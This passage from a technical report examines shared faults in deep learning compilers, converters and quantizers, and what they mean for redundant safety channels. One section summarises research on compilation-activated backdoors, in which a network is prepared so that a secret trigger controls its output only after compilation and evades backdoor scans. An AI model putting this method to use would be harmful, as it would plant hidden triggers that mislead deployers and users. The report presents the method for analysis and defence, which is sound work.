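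MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2 contain nothing like this sequence of operators, so the bug could not have affected a pair of channels built from them. An object detector that gathers a varying number of matches might contain it. Two detectors that did would both run the faulty code, but they would go wrong together only on images where each found more than one match. Even then, the misplaced values would probably differ.

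A design feature of one family of models can also trigger a bug. Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each word to earlier ones. In Google's Gemma 3, attention covers only a window of recent words in some layers and the whole text in others. Gu and colleagues report that vLLM applied the window to every layer. On a word problem about a sandwich order, the reference implementation gave $29. The output from vLLM began with the same three correct steps, but then added up the wrong numbers and gave $100. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a common benchmark, dropped by nearly 30%, and developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found the cause.

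A model whose layers all use full attention would not trigger this bug. Two models that mix full and windowed attention layers could both trigger it if the engine ran them with the same faulty code. Both might then give wrong answers about a long document with a crucial fact near the beginning, but a text shorter than the window should be safe. Their wrong answers would be more likely to agree on a yes-or-no question than in free text.

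To save time, PyTorch's compiler reuses code from earlier runs if a set of checks, called guards, detects no relevant change. In PyTorch issue 104984, a compiled model continued to use its old weights after a user had loaded new ones, according to *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026). No choice of architecture would have prevented this problem.

Suppose engineers send new weights to both channels of a safety camera because the old networks missed cyclists at night. With this bug, both channels would keep missing cyclists, and the engineers would believe they had solved the problem. All three conditions hold: both models contain the trigger, the fault is active on every image, and the outputs agree exactly where the old networks shared a weakness. Testing the new weights on a freshly started system would not reveal the bug, because that system would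 have no old weights to reuse.

Li and colleagues' counts give some idea of how often each kind of trigger occurs among reported bugs. All 23 faults in low-level code generation needed only a single operator, which many architectures might use. But 13 of them appeared only with extreme values, which different networks would probably produce on different inputs. Roughly 23 other bugs, including the one with argwhere, needed particular sequences of operators, which two different architectures are less likely to share. Five came from reusing outdated graphs. In one of these, a model that should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 on successive runs returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, because the guards did not track the counter the model used to look up the next number.

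Ordinary testing usually exposes a fault that affects every input, because it does so much damage, unless the fault depends on an event such as a change of weights. Faults that require extreme values or an unusual table size are more likely to reach deployment, and differences between the networks help most against these faults.

### Recurring faults in separate tools

The most direct way for two toolchains to have the same fault is to share a faulty component. Developers traced two of the 116 bugs in PyTorch's compiler to Triton, and either added a workaround in PyTorch or switched to a corrected version of Triton. A workaround in PyTorch does not protect other software that uses Triton. The share of bugs traced to Triton is small, but Li and colleagues searched only PyTorch's tracker, and users who recognized a Triton bug may have reported it to Triton's developers instead.

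Inference engines have dependencies of this kind too. vLLM has integrated torch.compile, so a bug in PyTorch's compiler can affect vLLM users. MLC-LLM, one of the engines in Liu and colleagues' survey, relies on TVM to compile its models. Gu and colleagues traced one of SGLang's silent errors to FlashInfer, a kernel library, and the fault would affect any other engine that called the kernel in the same way.

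Separate teams can also get the same thing wrong without sharing any code. SGLang also mishandled Gemma 3's attention window, but its fault was different. It set the wrong window size, and the model produced garbage. Someone who ran Gemma 3 on both engines could have received wrong answers from both, if the two faults were present at the same time. Comparing the answers would probably have exposed the problem, since one engine's were plausible and the other's were nonsense. Liu and colleagues point out that developers have to adapt an engine to each model and can easily overlook something in a new one. For engine developers, an unusual model feature is thus much like a difficult demand in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

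Ge and colleagues found that three frameworks had the same type of bug in how they reused compiled code. They reproduced 26 reported bugs, of which 21 were in PyTorch, four in JAX and one in TensorFlow. In 17 cases, the compiler reused code whose assumptions no longer held. In the other nine, the code was still usable but used outdated values or structures. One JAX program returned the correct solution, 1, when its cache on disk was empty, but returned its starting value, 10, when the cache already existed. None of the 15 reports they checked for a fourth framework, MindSpore, met their criteria.

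Any compiler that stores code for later use must check that the code is still valid before reusing it, and evidently it is easy to leave out a necessary check. PyTorch and JAX would not necessarily fail on the same occasion, because each of these bugs appears only after a specific history of earlier runs followed by a particular change. Two channels on different frameworks would need matching histories to fail together, which is most likely when the same people maintain both and update them together.

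Copied code could carry an identical bug from one framework to another. *Unraveling Code Clone Dynamics in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2024) examined nine frameworks, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX, and found identical or very similar files in different frameworks. The study covered copied code rather than bugs, so it supports this possibility but gives no example of a shared bug.

A specification that several tools implement, such as ONNX, can also lead them to make the same mistakes. By 2023, ONNX had published 18 versions of its operator definitions and updated existing operators 217 times, so a developer can easily follow an outdated definition. *Effective Random Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2023) reports that automated tests found such errors in two unrelated compilers. TVM mishandled an operator called Squeeze because its definition differed between versions,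 and SophGo's compiler supported only the old version of an operator. Jajal and colleagues expected more converter failures after larger ONNX updates, but the correlation was weak (0.34). Their test was crude because they had to match failures to updates by the date each failure was reported.

Compiler developers also use similar mathematical shortcuts. Automated tests in *NNSmith* (2022) found four cases of wrongly simplified expressions in ONNX Runtime and one in TVM. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) describes how PyTorch's compiler replaced the sum of a set of probabilities with exactly 1. Rounding can make the computed sum slightly lower than 1, so if the next step rounds it down to a whole number, the program should return 0, but the compiled version returns 1.

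Several surveys report that different tools have similar proportions of each type of bug. For the five inference engines, Liu and colleagues calculate correlations above 0.9 for symptoms and above 0.5 for root causes. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) compares vLLM with Transformers, a widely used library of language models, and finds that incorrect use of programming interfaces is the leading cause of bugs in both (48% in vLLM and 32% in Transformers). The two ONNX converters are also similar, with wrong models making up 30% and 35% of their failures.

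This is weak evidence of common faults. Crashes account for about two thirds of the bugs in the inference engines, and a high correlation is almost inevitable when one of only six categories is that large. More importantly, two engines can have the same proportion of incorrect algorithms without sharing any. Counts of bug types give no information about the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula, which depends on whether the tools fail on the same demands.

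### What issue trackers leave out

The surveys can't provide failure rates, because nobody knows how many runs were correct. The number of reports is a poor substitute. When Liu and colleagues collected their data, vLLM had 1,200 closed reports with a bug label and llama.cpp had 184, although llama.cpp had nearly twice as many GitHub stars, a common measure of popularity. Differences in how the projects label and close reports could explain much of the gap.

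Silent faults are probably more common than the surveys suggest. Yuan and colleagues note that crashes are easier to detect and report than silent faults. Tambon and colleagues add that users who get poor results may blame their own code, since nothing points to the framework. Even after noticing an error, developers often need a second implementation to find its origin. In about half of the cases in vLLM and SGLang, they compared the results with those of another framework. People who run a well-known language model can also compare its benchmark scores with published ones, but a company with a private image classifier has no published scores to use.

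The researchers also excluded some cases themselves. Li and colleagues excluded 93 reports of wrong outputs that developers had not confirmed and ten whose cause remained unclear. Most of the surveys use only closed reports, which leaves out faults that nobody has explained. Liu and colleagues omitted closed-source engines because their bug reports are not accessible. A manufacturer that relies on a chip vendor's proprietary compiler can therefore learn little about that compiler from this research.

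None of these surveys records whether two deployed models failed on the same input. A typical report describes one user's experience with one model on one deployment path. Duplicate reports come closest to the missing evidence, because they can show that a single fault affected several users, possibly running quite different models. But researchers remove duplicates to avoid counting a bug twice. Li and colleagues dropped 34, and Ge and colleagues dropped 12. A study of those discarded reports could estimate how often different architectures contain the same trigger. It would provide much less evidence about whether the fault is active in both models at once, since two users who report the same bug have usually not given their models the same input.

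## Experiments comparing compilers, converters and devices

Experiments can provide much of the information missing from issue trackers, because researchers choose the inputs and count every result. Some researchers generate thousands of artificial networks to find bugs in a compiler. Others take a few well-known networks and count how many predicted labels change when they switch the converter, browser or phone.

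### How differential testing works

Nobody can work out by hand what a randomly generated network should return, so bug hunters use differential testing. They run one model through two tools and treat a large disagreement as a sign that at least one tool is wrong. CRADLE, an early system from 2019, cross-checked several back ends to find and locate bugs in deep learning libraries, according to *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2019).

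Later systems generate their own test models, and the main difficulty is making them valid. A compiler rejects a graph whose parts don't fit together, such as one that multiplies two matrices with incompatible sizes. *NNSmith* avoids such graphs by giving each operator a short specification of the arrays it accepts and the array it returns. It adds one operator at a time and uses a constraint solver to find sizes that satisfy all the specifications.

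Earlier generators kept their models valid in simpler ways and missed bugs as a result. For example, TVM crashed on a program that added the output of a convolution, an array of shape 1 × 2 × 1 × 48, to an array of shape 1 × 1 × 48. LEMON could not generate this program because it avoided operators that change an array's shape. GraphFuzzer would have sliced an array of the wrong size to make it fit, and the slicing would have hidden the bug. Adding an array of shape 1 × 1 × 1 instead would also have hidden it.

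The test model then needs weights and inputs. Random numbers often lead to infinities or NaN ("not a number"), the result of operations such as taking the square root of a negative number. With PyTorch's default weights, this happened in 56.8% of the 20-operator models that NNSmith generated. Two correct tools can handle such values differently, so comparing their outputs is unreliable once one appears anywhere in the graph, even if the final output looks normal. Up to 41% of the bug reports from earlier test systems may have been false alarms for this reason. NNSmith adjusts the weights and inputs step by step until no operator produces an infinity or NaN, and this works for 98% of its models.

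Next the software runs the compiled model and a reference implementation on the same inputs and compares the outputs, allowing for some rounding error. Like a two-channel redundant system, this test can miss a fault that both channels share. If the compiled model and the reference call the same faulty kernel, their outputs agree and the test passes.

When the outputs disagree, the failing model usually contains many operators unrelated to the bug, so the researchers delete operators and simplify settings for as long as the failure persists. The conditions that remain can be very specific. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* describes a bug in PyTorch's compiler that involves adding a number y, the output of a common activation function, to eʸ. The two terms should almost cancel when y is close to about −0.57, but the compiled program lost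 the cancellation and its output was far from that of the uncompiled version. The bug also required single precision and at least 10,000 input elements. For this bug to affect two channels together, both would have to compute this unusual sum and produce values of y close to −0.57 on the same image.

To locate a fault, researchers can print the output of every layer under both tools and look for where the outputs diverge. Guo and colleagues did this by hand for two of their experiments, but the results are harder to interpret than one might expect.

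### What the generators have found

Two recent test generators still find many bugs after years of such testing. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) introduces OATest, which focuses on the rewrites that compilers use to speed up a network. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis* introduces Reprise, which learns to avoid triggering bugs it has already found. If adding an operator would complete a known trigger, Reprise replaces that operator before compiling the program.

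| Generator | Software under test | New bugs | Confirmed by developers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSmith | TVM, TensorRT, ONNX Runtime, PyTorch | 72 | 58 | 51 |
| OATest | TVM, ONNX Runtime | 56 | 42 | 24 |
| Reprise | TVM, PyTorch, ONNX Runtime | 25 | 19 | 7 |

The bug totals can't be used to rank the generators, because the search times differed. NNSmith's bugs took seven months to find, OATest's took two weeks, and Reprise found all but one of its bugs within a month. The totals also include crashes, which matter less here than silent faults. OATest found 56 more bugs in TVM and ONNX Runtime, although both had been frequent targets for years by 2025. Of the 42 that developers confirmed, 33 were in the optimizations. Only five of those 33 involved more than one optimization, so most did not depend on a rare interaction between passes.

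These tools also show roughly how often different programs contain the same trigger. Before building Reprise, its developers used an existing generator, NeuRI, to produce 10,000 programs for each of three compilers, and sorted the resulting crashes by cause. Four bugs caused all 127 crash reports in TVM, and one of those bugs caused 82 of the reports. In ONNX Runtime, 272 of 276 reports came from one operator that lacked a double-precision version. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis* concludes that varied programs do not trigger varied bugs.

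These bugs threaten redundancy less than it might seem. The TVM bug that caused the most crashes affected only 82 of 10,000 programs. If an engineer picked two of these programs at random as redundant channels, the chance that both contained the trigger would be about one in 15,000. Real image networks probably share triggers more often, because nearly all of them are stacks of convolutions and so are far more alike than random programs. However, a bug in an ordinary convolution affects so many users that someone is likely to report it early.

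Test generators also miss some bugs. To save memory, Reprise limits every array dimension to 32, and it draws inputs from narrow ranges such as −1 to 1. MobileNetV2 typically takes images 224 pixels wide. A kernel that fails only on rows longer than 32 would pass all of Reprise's tests but fail in the first layer of many image networks.

### One network on different paths

Guo and colleagues trained seven networks in TensorFlow, converted them to three other frameworks without changing the weights, and compared their accuracy on real test images before and after. Most of the networks were as accurate as before. But the accuracy of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, fell from 82.66% to 74.35% on CIFAR-10 when it was converted to CNTK, Microsoft's framework at the time.

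For one image that changed label, the two versions' outputs at the first activation layer agreed to about seven digits. At the last layer, the TensorFlow version scored class 0 highest, at 5.76, while the CNTK version gave class 0 a score of 1.92 and scored class 8 highest, at 4.97. Guo and colleagues attribute this to small differences in computation that grow as they pass through the layers.

There are reasons to doubt that rounding alone can do this. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compiled a deeper ResNet, with 34 layers, using three compilers, and its outputs changed by less than a millionth. Guo and colleagues also saw the same pattern when they ran ResNet-20 in a web browser with TensorFlow.js. The early layers agreed closely with the original, but the last layer did not, and accuracy fell to 77.08%. TensorFlow.js developers confirmed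 that the cause was a bug in how the software handled 1 × 1 convolutions through WebGL, the browser's interface to the graphics card. A conversion fault seems more likely than rounding to explain the CNTK result too, although nobody identified one.

The browser bug is an example of false diversity. Guo and colleagues tested Chrome, Firefox and Safari, which come from three organizations, and accuracy was 77.08% in all three. A system with one channel in each browser would have looked diverse, but the channels would have shared the fault completely. The net loss was 558 correct answers on 10,000 test images, so at least 558 images went from a right answer to a wrong one.

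Standard test images can fail to reveal such problems. Guo and colleagues also moved four of the networks to three Android and three Apple devices, where accuracy on the standard test sets changed by at most 0.04 percentage points. They then generated 28,000 altered CIFAR-10 images, chosen to expose differences between the original and the converted networks. ResNet-20's accuracy on these images was 77.70% on the server and on every Android device, but between 76.26% and 77.03% on the Apple devices.

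*DeltaNN* (2023) tested more conversions, 36 in total. It converted three image classifiers (MobileNetV2, ResNet101 and InceptionV3) in every direction between PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite. Eleven conversions failed, 15 produced a model that ran but gave different labels for some of the 5,500 test images, and ten changed no labels. Varying the compiler's optimization level did not change any labels. In this experiment at least, converters were a much greater danger than the optimizer, which is the part OATest was designed to test.

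The damage from a bad conversion varies widely. *Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition* (2023) reports cases in which up to 100% of labels changed, which any trial run would expose. The paper also describes a less obvious case, in which converting InceptionV3 from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite changed 240 of 5,500 labels (4.4%). An engineer who tried that converted network on a dozen photographs would have a better than even chance of seeing no changed labels.

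In *FetaFix*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) traced the causes of the 15 faulty conversions. Their software compares the inputs, structure and parameters of the converted network with those of the original and tries to repair any differences. In nine of the 15 cases, image preprocessing mattered. Frameworks differ in how they handle preprocessing steps such as resizing a photograph and rescaling its pixel values. If an engineer prepares the images wrongly, labels will change even when the converter has copied every weight correctly. Some apparent converter errors are therefore mistakes in the code around the network, and using a different converter would not fix them.

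### Separating the toolchain from the camera

Outside the laboratory, two devices rarely receive the same pixels. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) tried to find out how much of the variation between phones comes from the camera and how much from the software and chip that run the network. They mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room, displayed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and classified the phones' photographs with the same MobileNetV2 model, keeping its weights fixed.

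They called a picture unstable if at least one phone led to a correct label and at least one to a clearly wrong label. Between 14% and 17% of the pictures were unstable. This was almost invisible in the network's accuracy, which was between 59% and 64% for every phone. They then varied one stage at a time.

| What differed | Unstable images |
|---|---|
| Five phones photographing the same screen | 14–17% |
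| Software that turns raw camera data into a picture | 14.11% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 9.66% |
| JPEG quality setting | 7.6% |
| Five phones running the network on the same JPEG files | 0.64% |
| Five phones running the network on the same PNG files | None |

The last two rows come from a different set of phones, which had five different processors and were tested on a fixed set of photographs. With JPEG files, the Huawei and Xiaomi phones gave identical results, and so did the Samsung, Google and Sony phones, but the two groups sometimes disagreed. Cidon and colleagues checked the decoded images and found that the Huawei and Xiaomi phones had decoded the same files into different pixels from the other group. The disagreements disappeared with PNG files, which use lossless compression.

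Camera software and file formats caused far more changed labels than the processor or operating system. If two devices in the field give different labels, an engineer can't attribute the difference to the compiler without first checking that both received the same pixels. The result is consistent with Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's finding that a network can give byte-identical outputs on several chips.

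The last row does not show that the toolchain is free of faults. Cidon and colleagues wrote one app for this test and ran it on five phones. If the app's runtime had contained a fault that recurred on every phone, all five would have agreed on the wrong label, and the measured instability would still have been zero. Only a comparison with a different deployment path, or with the true labels, would have revealed the fault.

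Redundant channels that share a camera and a JPEG decoder will receive the same distorted picture, whatever compilers they use. If each channel has its own camera, some of the variation in the table's first row becomes useful, because when one network misclassifies its photograph, the other may still classify a nearly identical one correctly. Cidon and colleagues took two photographs one second apart with the same untouched phone, and the network labelled one "bubble" and the other, correctly, "water bottle".

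### The missing experiment on joint errors

None of these studies ran several different networks through one faulty tool and reported which images the networks failed on together. They give a separate rate for each network, which is very weak evidence about joint failure. If a converter changes the labels that each of two networks assigns to 240 of 5,500 images, the number of images whose labels change in both could be anywhere from none to 240. If the changes were unrelated, the expected number would be about ten.

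Guo and colleagues came close to making the missing measurement when they studied the browser bug. They ran VGG-16, another image classifier, through the same version of TensorFlow.js on the same CIFAR-10 images. ResNet-20 lost more than five percentage points of accuracy, but VGG-16 stayed at 84.70% in every browser. The usual design of VGG-16 contains no 1 × 1 convolutions, so it probably did not trigger the bug. If these two networks had been used as channels, the bug would have affected only one, and comparing their outputs might have revealed it. Diverse architectures should give this kind of protection, though this example covers only one bug and one pair of networks.

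In *FetaFix*, Louloudakis and colleagues report small errors in the weights of all three networks (MobileNetV2, ResNet101 and InceptionV3) after conversion. They blame TFLiteConverter in one passage and tf2onnx in another. Whichever converter was responsible, the fault affected all three networks despite their differences. The published rates don't show whether it changed the same labels in each.

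An experiment to settle the matter would not be very difficult. Researchers could start with a silent bug that developers have already fixed, which would give them a faulty and a repaired version of a tool that differ as little as possible. They would then take perhaps a dozen networks with different architectures, trained on separate data for the same task, and run them through both versions. They should use the same device throughout and store the images as decoded pixels, to exclude the effects that Cidon and colleagues measured.

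The researchers would record the label each network gives every image under each version. The share of networks whose outputs change by more than rounding would estimate how often the trigger is present. For pairs of networks that both contain the trigger, the researchers would measure how much their sets of spoiled images overlap to find how often the fault is active in both at once. They would also compare the wrong labels to find how often a voter would accept them. Finally, they would use the repaired version to identify each network's ordinary mistakes, and could then calculate all four covariance terms for each pair.

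Some of the changes would come from rounding, so the researchers would need to run the networks through two correct versions to get a baseline to subtract. Rare bugs are a bigger obstacle, because a fault that spoils one image in 100,000 would hardly show up in a test set of ordinary size. The researchers would have to choose more damaging bugs or plant faults deliberately. Others have already planted faults in the compiled code of image classifiers to see how different devices respond. A new experiment would still need to keep the results for each image and include enough bugs that the result doesn't depend on one odd case.

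### Behaviour that appears only after compilation

The experiments so far have concerned bugs, but Chen and colleagues asked whether a compiler that works as intended can change a network's behavior, and whether an attacker could exploit this. They distinguish three standards for faithful compilation. The strictest requires the compiled network to give the same scores as the original for every possible input. The second requires only the same label for every input. Since nobody can check every input, engineers in practice settle for the third, which requires the same label on a finite sample.

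Chen and colleagues tested three networks with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA card, using 100 random test images in each case. The scores always differed slightly but no label changed, so every compiler failed the strictest standard and met the weakest. However, 100 images are too few to rule out rare label changes. If a compiler changes a fraction p of all labels, the probability that n random images include none of the changes is (1 − p)ⁿ. A compiler that changed 3% of labels would therefore pass this test about one time in 20, and one that changed 0.1% would pass about nine times in ten.

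Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this gap by preparing a network that behaves normally until it is compiled. Before compilation, a secret pattern in the image, called a trigger, had no effect on the network's answers. After compilation, the trigger controlled the answer every time, while images without it received the same labels as before. The compilers were official, unmodified releases, and the attack relied only on the rounding differences that they all introduce. It worked on six networks, with three compilers and two hardware platforms. Four established methods for detecting such backdoors found nothing wrong with the uncompiled networks.

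Someone must first prepare the network maliciously, so this result does not show that compilers create backdoors on their own. Two teams that train their own networks from scratch are safe from this attack, but two teams that adapt the same downloaded model may both inherit a backdoor from it. They cannot rely on different compilers for protection, because the attack carried over from one compiler to another. Running the network uncompiled in one channel would be more useful, since that channel would not respond to the trigger and its output would differ from the compiled channel's when the trigger appeared.

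Chen and colleagues also looked for the effect in networks that were not designed to produce it. They took 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, including one with more than 220 million downloads. They searched for inputs whose top two scores were so close that rounding in the compiler could change which was higher. In 31 of the models, they isolated a pattern that changed the prediction after compilation.

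The figure of 31 is the number of models on which a determined search succeeded, and it doesn't measure how often users meet such inputs. The result is only mildly worrying for redundancy, because a near tie depends on a network's particular weights. A pattern that changes one network's prediction will usually not change that of a differently trained network, except perhaps on images that are ambiguous for both.

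It is more troubling for anyone who tests only the source model, the network as it ran in the training framework. Accuracy figures, safety tests and backdoor scans of the source model all apply to a program the customer will never run. Repeating them on the compiled network would catch a bad conversion like that of ResNet-20 if the fault affects some of the test images. Repeating them with ordinary images would not have exposed Chen and colleagues' backdoor, because the source and compiled versions agreed on all of those images.

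## Experiments on quantization

A quantizer deliberately changes a network's numbers, and engineers accept that this will change some of its answers, whereas a compiler should change none. The same quantizer can therefore do the same kind of damage to two channels even if the software has no bugs. How often the channels would fail together depends on what causes the damage and which inputs it affects.

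### Scale, zero point, rounding and clipping

The most common method, uniform quantization, moves every number to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid and stores that point as a whole number. The scale s is the distance between neighbouring points, and the zero point z is the whole number that stands for 0. Signed 8-bit integers run from −128 to 127, so a value x becomes

q = clip(round(x/s) + z, −128, 127)

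where clipping replaces anything outside the range with the nearer end of it. The stored integer then stands for the value s(q − z).

With a scale of 0.1 and a zero point of 0, the value 3.14 becomes the integer 31, which represents 3.1. The value 14 would need the integer 140, but the largest available is 127, so clipping turns 14 into 12.7. Rounding changes a value by at most half a step, which is 0.05 here, but the error from clipping has no such limit, and even 40 would become 12.7.

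The zero point is useful when the values are mostly on one side of zero. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so a zero point of 0 wastes the negative half of the integers. A scale of 0.05 with a zero point of −128 covers the range from 0 to 12.75 in steps about half the size that a zero point of 0 would require.

A quantizer can read the range of the weights from the model file. Activations, the intermediate values inside the network, depend on the input. Engineers therefore run sample inputs, called calibration data, and the quantizer sets the scales from the activations that occur. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) used 256 inputs for each calibration. Dynamic quantization avoids this step by measuring the range of the activations each time the network runs.

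One extreme value, or outlier, can make the grid too coarse for the other numbers that share its scale. Suppose one filter in a layer has weights up to 12.7 and another only up to 0.127. With a shared scale of 0.1, every weight in the second filter becomes −0.1, 0 or 0.1. If the second filter has its own scale of 0.001, it can use all the integers. Engineers call these per-channel scales, but these channels are unrelated to redundant channels.

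Language models often store each weight in 4 bits, which allows 16 integers. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) includes code for a short quantizer that divides the weights into groups and spaces the integers evenly between the smallest and largest weight in each group. If a group's weights lie between −1 and 1, they can use all 16 integers. Adding one weight of 10 would increase the step between representable values from 0.13 to 0.73 and leave the ordinary weights with only four integers. With small groups, an outlier reduces precision only for the few weights grouped with it.

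A model's accuracy depends on the details of the number format as well as its number of bits. MXFP4 and NVFP4 are two current 4-bit formats that give each small block of numbers its own scale. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports an average accuracy gap of 10% between them, and that two simple additions to MXFP4 reduced the gap to less than 1%.

### Bugs, settings and lost precision

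Two channels can share a quantization error because the quantizer has a bug, because engineers reused a poor setting or calibration set, or because both channels lost precision as intended. A second quantizer protects well only against the bug.

Rane looked at all three. The experiment ran four image classifiers and one text classifier through the documented recipes of ONNX Runtime, TensorRT, ExecuTorch (PyTorch's runtime for phones and other small devices) and LiteRT (the new name of TensorFlow Lite). It found five defects, one of them in Apple's Core ML converter. Each defect made the conversion fail or stopped the runtime from loading the finished model, so none could have passed a wrong output to a voter.

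A more dangerous problem, which Rane does not count as a bug, is that LiteRT's 8-bit models can return their scores as raw integers, leaving the calling program to apply the scale and zero point. If the program skips this step, the labels still come out right because the highest score is still the highest. But with a scale of 1/256 and a zero point of −128, a confidence of 0.55 is returned as 13, so an alarm that should go off below 0.6 does not. Two channels with the same calling code would both miss the alarm.

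Calibration data can cause joint failures even when the code has no mistakes. Suppose engineers calibrate both networks of a safety camera with the same daytime photographs, none of which contains glare from a low sun. Glare may then push activations in both networks beyond their calibrated ranges, and clipping would distort both on the same images. A different quantizer calibrated on the same photographs would probably set similar ranges. Researchers often reuse calibration data across networks. *Replay the Curvature* (2026) used the same 255 documents for language models with 397 billion and 70 billion parameters. This allows a fair comparison of methods, but it would be poor practice for a team that needs two independent channels.

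The choice of calibration data has a surprisingly large effect on a quantized model's labels. Rane quantized ResNet-50 twice with the same ONNX Runtime recipe but different calibration images, and the two versions gave different labels for 3.4% of 7,854 test images. Each version differs from the original model about as often. Using separate calibration sets would therefore be a simple way to make two channels' quantization errors less alike, though nobody has shown how much this reduces joint failures.

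Quantization loses precision even when the software and settings are correct. Rane tried to find the source of this loss by restoring parts of the quantized image networks to full precision. Restoring every quantized operation returned at least 95.7% of the changed labels to their original values. No single type of operation accounted for more than 61%, so one faulty kernel is unlikely to explain most of the changes.

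By contrast, all 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision reproduced every label. This result looks much better than that of Louloudakis and colleagues, who found changed labels in 15 of 36 conversions. Rane used newer tools, but also prepared each image once and gave every runtime the same numbers, which ruled out the preprocessing mistakes that caused many of the earlier failures.

### Changed answers behind a steady average

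Early researchers had to search for inputs on which a network and its low-precision version disagree. *TensorFuzz* (2018) reduced the precision of a network for recognizing handwritten digits from 32 to 16 bits and found no disagreements on the standard test images. A program that repeatedly altered the images then produced disagreements for 70% of the examples it started from, while purely random alterations produced none. *DiffChaser* (2019) automated a similar search. *DiverGet* (2022) compared DiffChaser with a newer method. In one test where DiffChaser was the slower of the two, it still found a first disagreement in an average of 14 seconds.

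Bad weather in images can expose disagreements between a network and its quantized version, as a search program can. In *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) quantized eight networks with TensorFlow Lite and Core ML and tested them on both ordinary and altered data. For LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, 8-bit quantization with TensorFlow Lite changed the labels of 14 of 10,000 ordinary images and 542 images with artificial fog. Altered data produced more disagreements than ordinary data in 82% of the comparisons.

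Quantization can change many of a model's answers while its accuracy stays about the same. On wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras, a 16-bit Core ML version of the network DenseNet-121 labelled 216 photographs differently from the original, but its accuracy was exactly the same. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) defines a flip as an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The paper reports tests of six quantization schemes on language models. Accuracy usually stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, but five of the six schemes produced many flips, up to 13.6% of answers.

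After quantization, about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, even though a multiple-choice question has several wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most probable options. For the largest Llama 2 model, the average margin was 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. A 4-bit version of this model changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones, and more than a third of changed wrong answers typically become right.

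Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, turned the idea into a formula. They studied reward models, which score the answers of other language models so that a developer can pick the better one. If m is the original margin between two scores and quantization adds random noise with standard deviation σ, the preference reverses with probability

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin equal to σ gives a 16% chance of a flip, and a margin of 3σ about 0.1%. In 30 settings with ordinary reward models, at least 89% of flips had margins below 2σ, and the formula always somewhat overestimated the total. It did worse for chat models acting as judges. For one of them it predicted flips in 23.6% of comparisons, but the actual figure was 37.6%.

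Quantization can also change answers that were not near ties. Hu and colleagues found 226 changed labels on CIFAR-10 where the margin had been above 0.95, all from TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit quantization. An engineer can attribute a changed near tie to lost precision, but should investigate when an answer that had looked certain changes.

In current models, quantization can still change individual answers while accuracy stays nearly the same. Shewale and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization reversed between 1.1% and 12.3% of preferences. In one model, 60 decisions got worse and 59 got better, so accuracy barely changed. *Chinese Decision* (2026) tested three language models on 307,900 decisions each with Q8_0, a popular 8-bit format. Accuracy changed by at most 0.018 points, but between 948 and 1,240 answers flipped in each direction. In a smaller test, moving one of the models to another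 runtime at the same precision changed as many answers as quantizing it.

Developers still tend to report averages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), for example, reports that the released 4-bit version of its 375-billion-parameter model loses 0.6 points of average accuracy. Such a figure guarantees little about whether the two versions answer the same questions correctly. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if two versions both have accuracy α, the share of questions that both answer correctly can be anywhere from 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to α. At 60% accuracy, it could be as low as 20%.

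In chatbots, quantization flips can be hard to distinguish from other variation, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) ran the same Llama model twice and got different safety verdicts on 18.9% of prompts, compared with 19.4% between the original and a 4-bit version. An image classifier normally has no such randomness, so quantization flips are a larger part of its unreliability.

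### Overlap between different networks

Separate flip rates do not show how often two networks change their labels on the same image, just as the separate rates for faulty conversions do not show how often failures coincide. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that fog is one reason to expect overlap, since it raised the number of changed labels from 14 to 542 for LeNet-1 and from 4 to 321 for the related network LeNet-5. Suppose 1% of images are foggy, and the two networks' changes are unrelated within the foggy images and within the clear ones. Both networks would then change their labels on the same image about 13 times as often as they would if their changes were unrelated across all images. This is the same effect as with Eckhardt and Lee's two coins, with fog as the shared condition.

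Different quantizers change the labels of many of the same inputs when the network stays the same. For ResNet-50, ExecuTorch changed the labels of about 195 images and LiteRT about 190. If the changes were unrelated, about five images would be on both lists, but Rane's figures imply about 150. Some overlap is expected because these two quantizers prepare the network in similar ways for similar kernels, but every pair of quantizers overlapped at least 6.8 times as much as chance would produce. A second quantizer adds little diversity if both channels run the same network, because the top two classes have nearly equal scores on the same images.

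The choice of network also affects how much damage a quantizer does:

| Network | ONNX Runtime | TensorRT | ExecuTorch | LiteRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.1% | 8.1% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| DeiT tiny | 9.7% | Failed | Failed | 3.7% |
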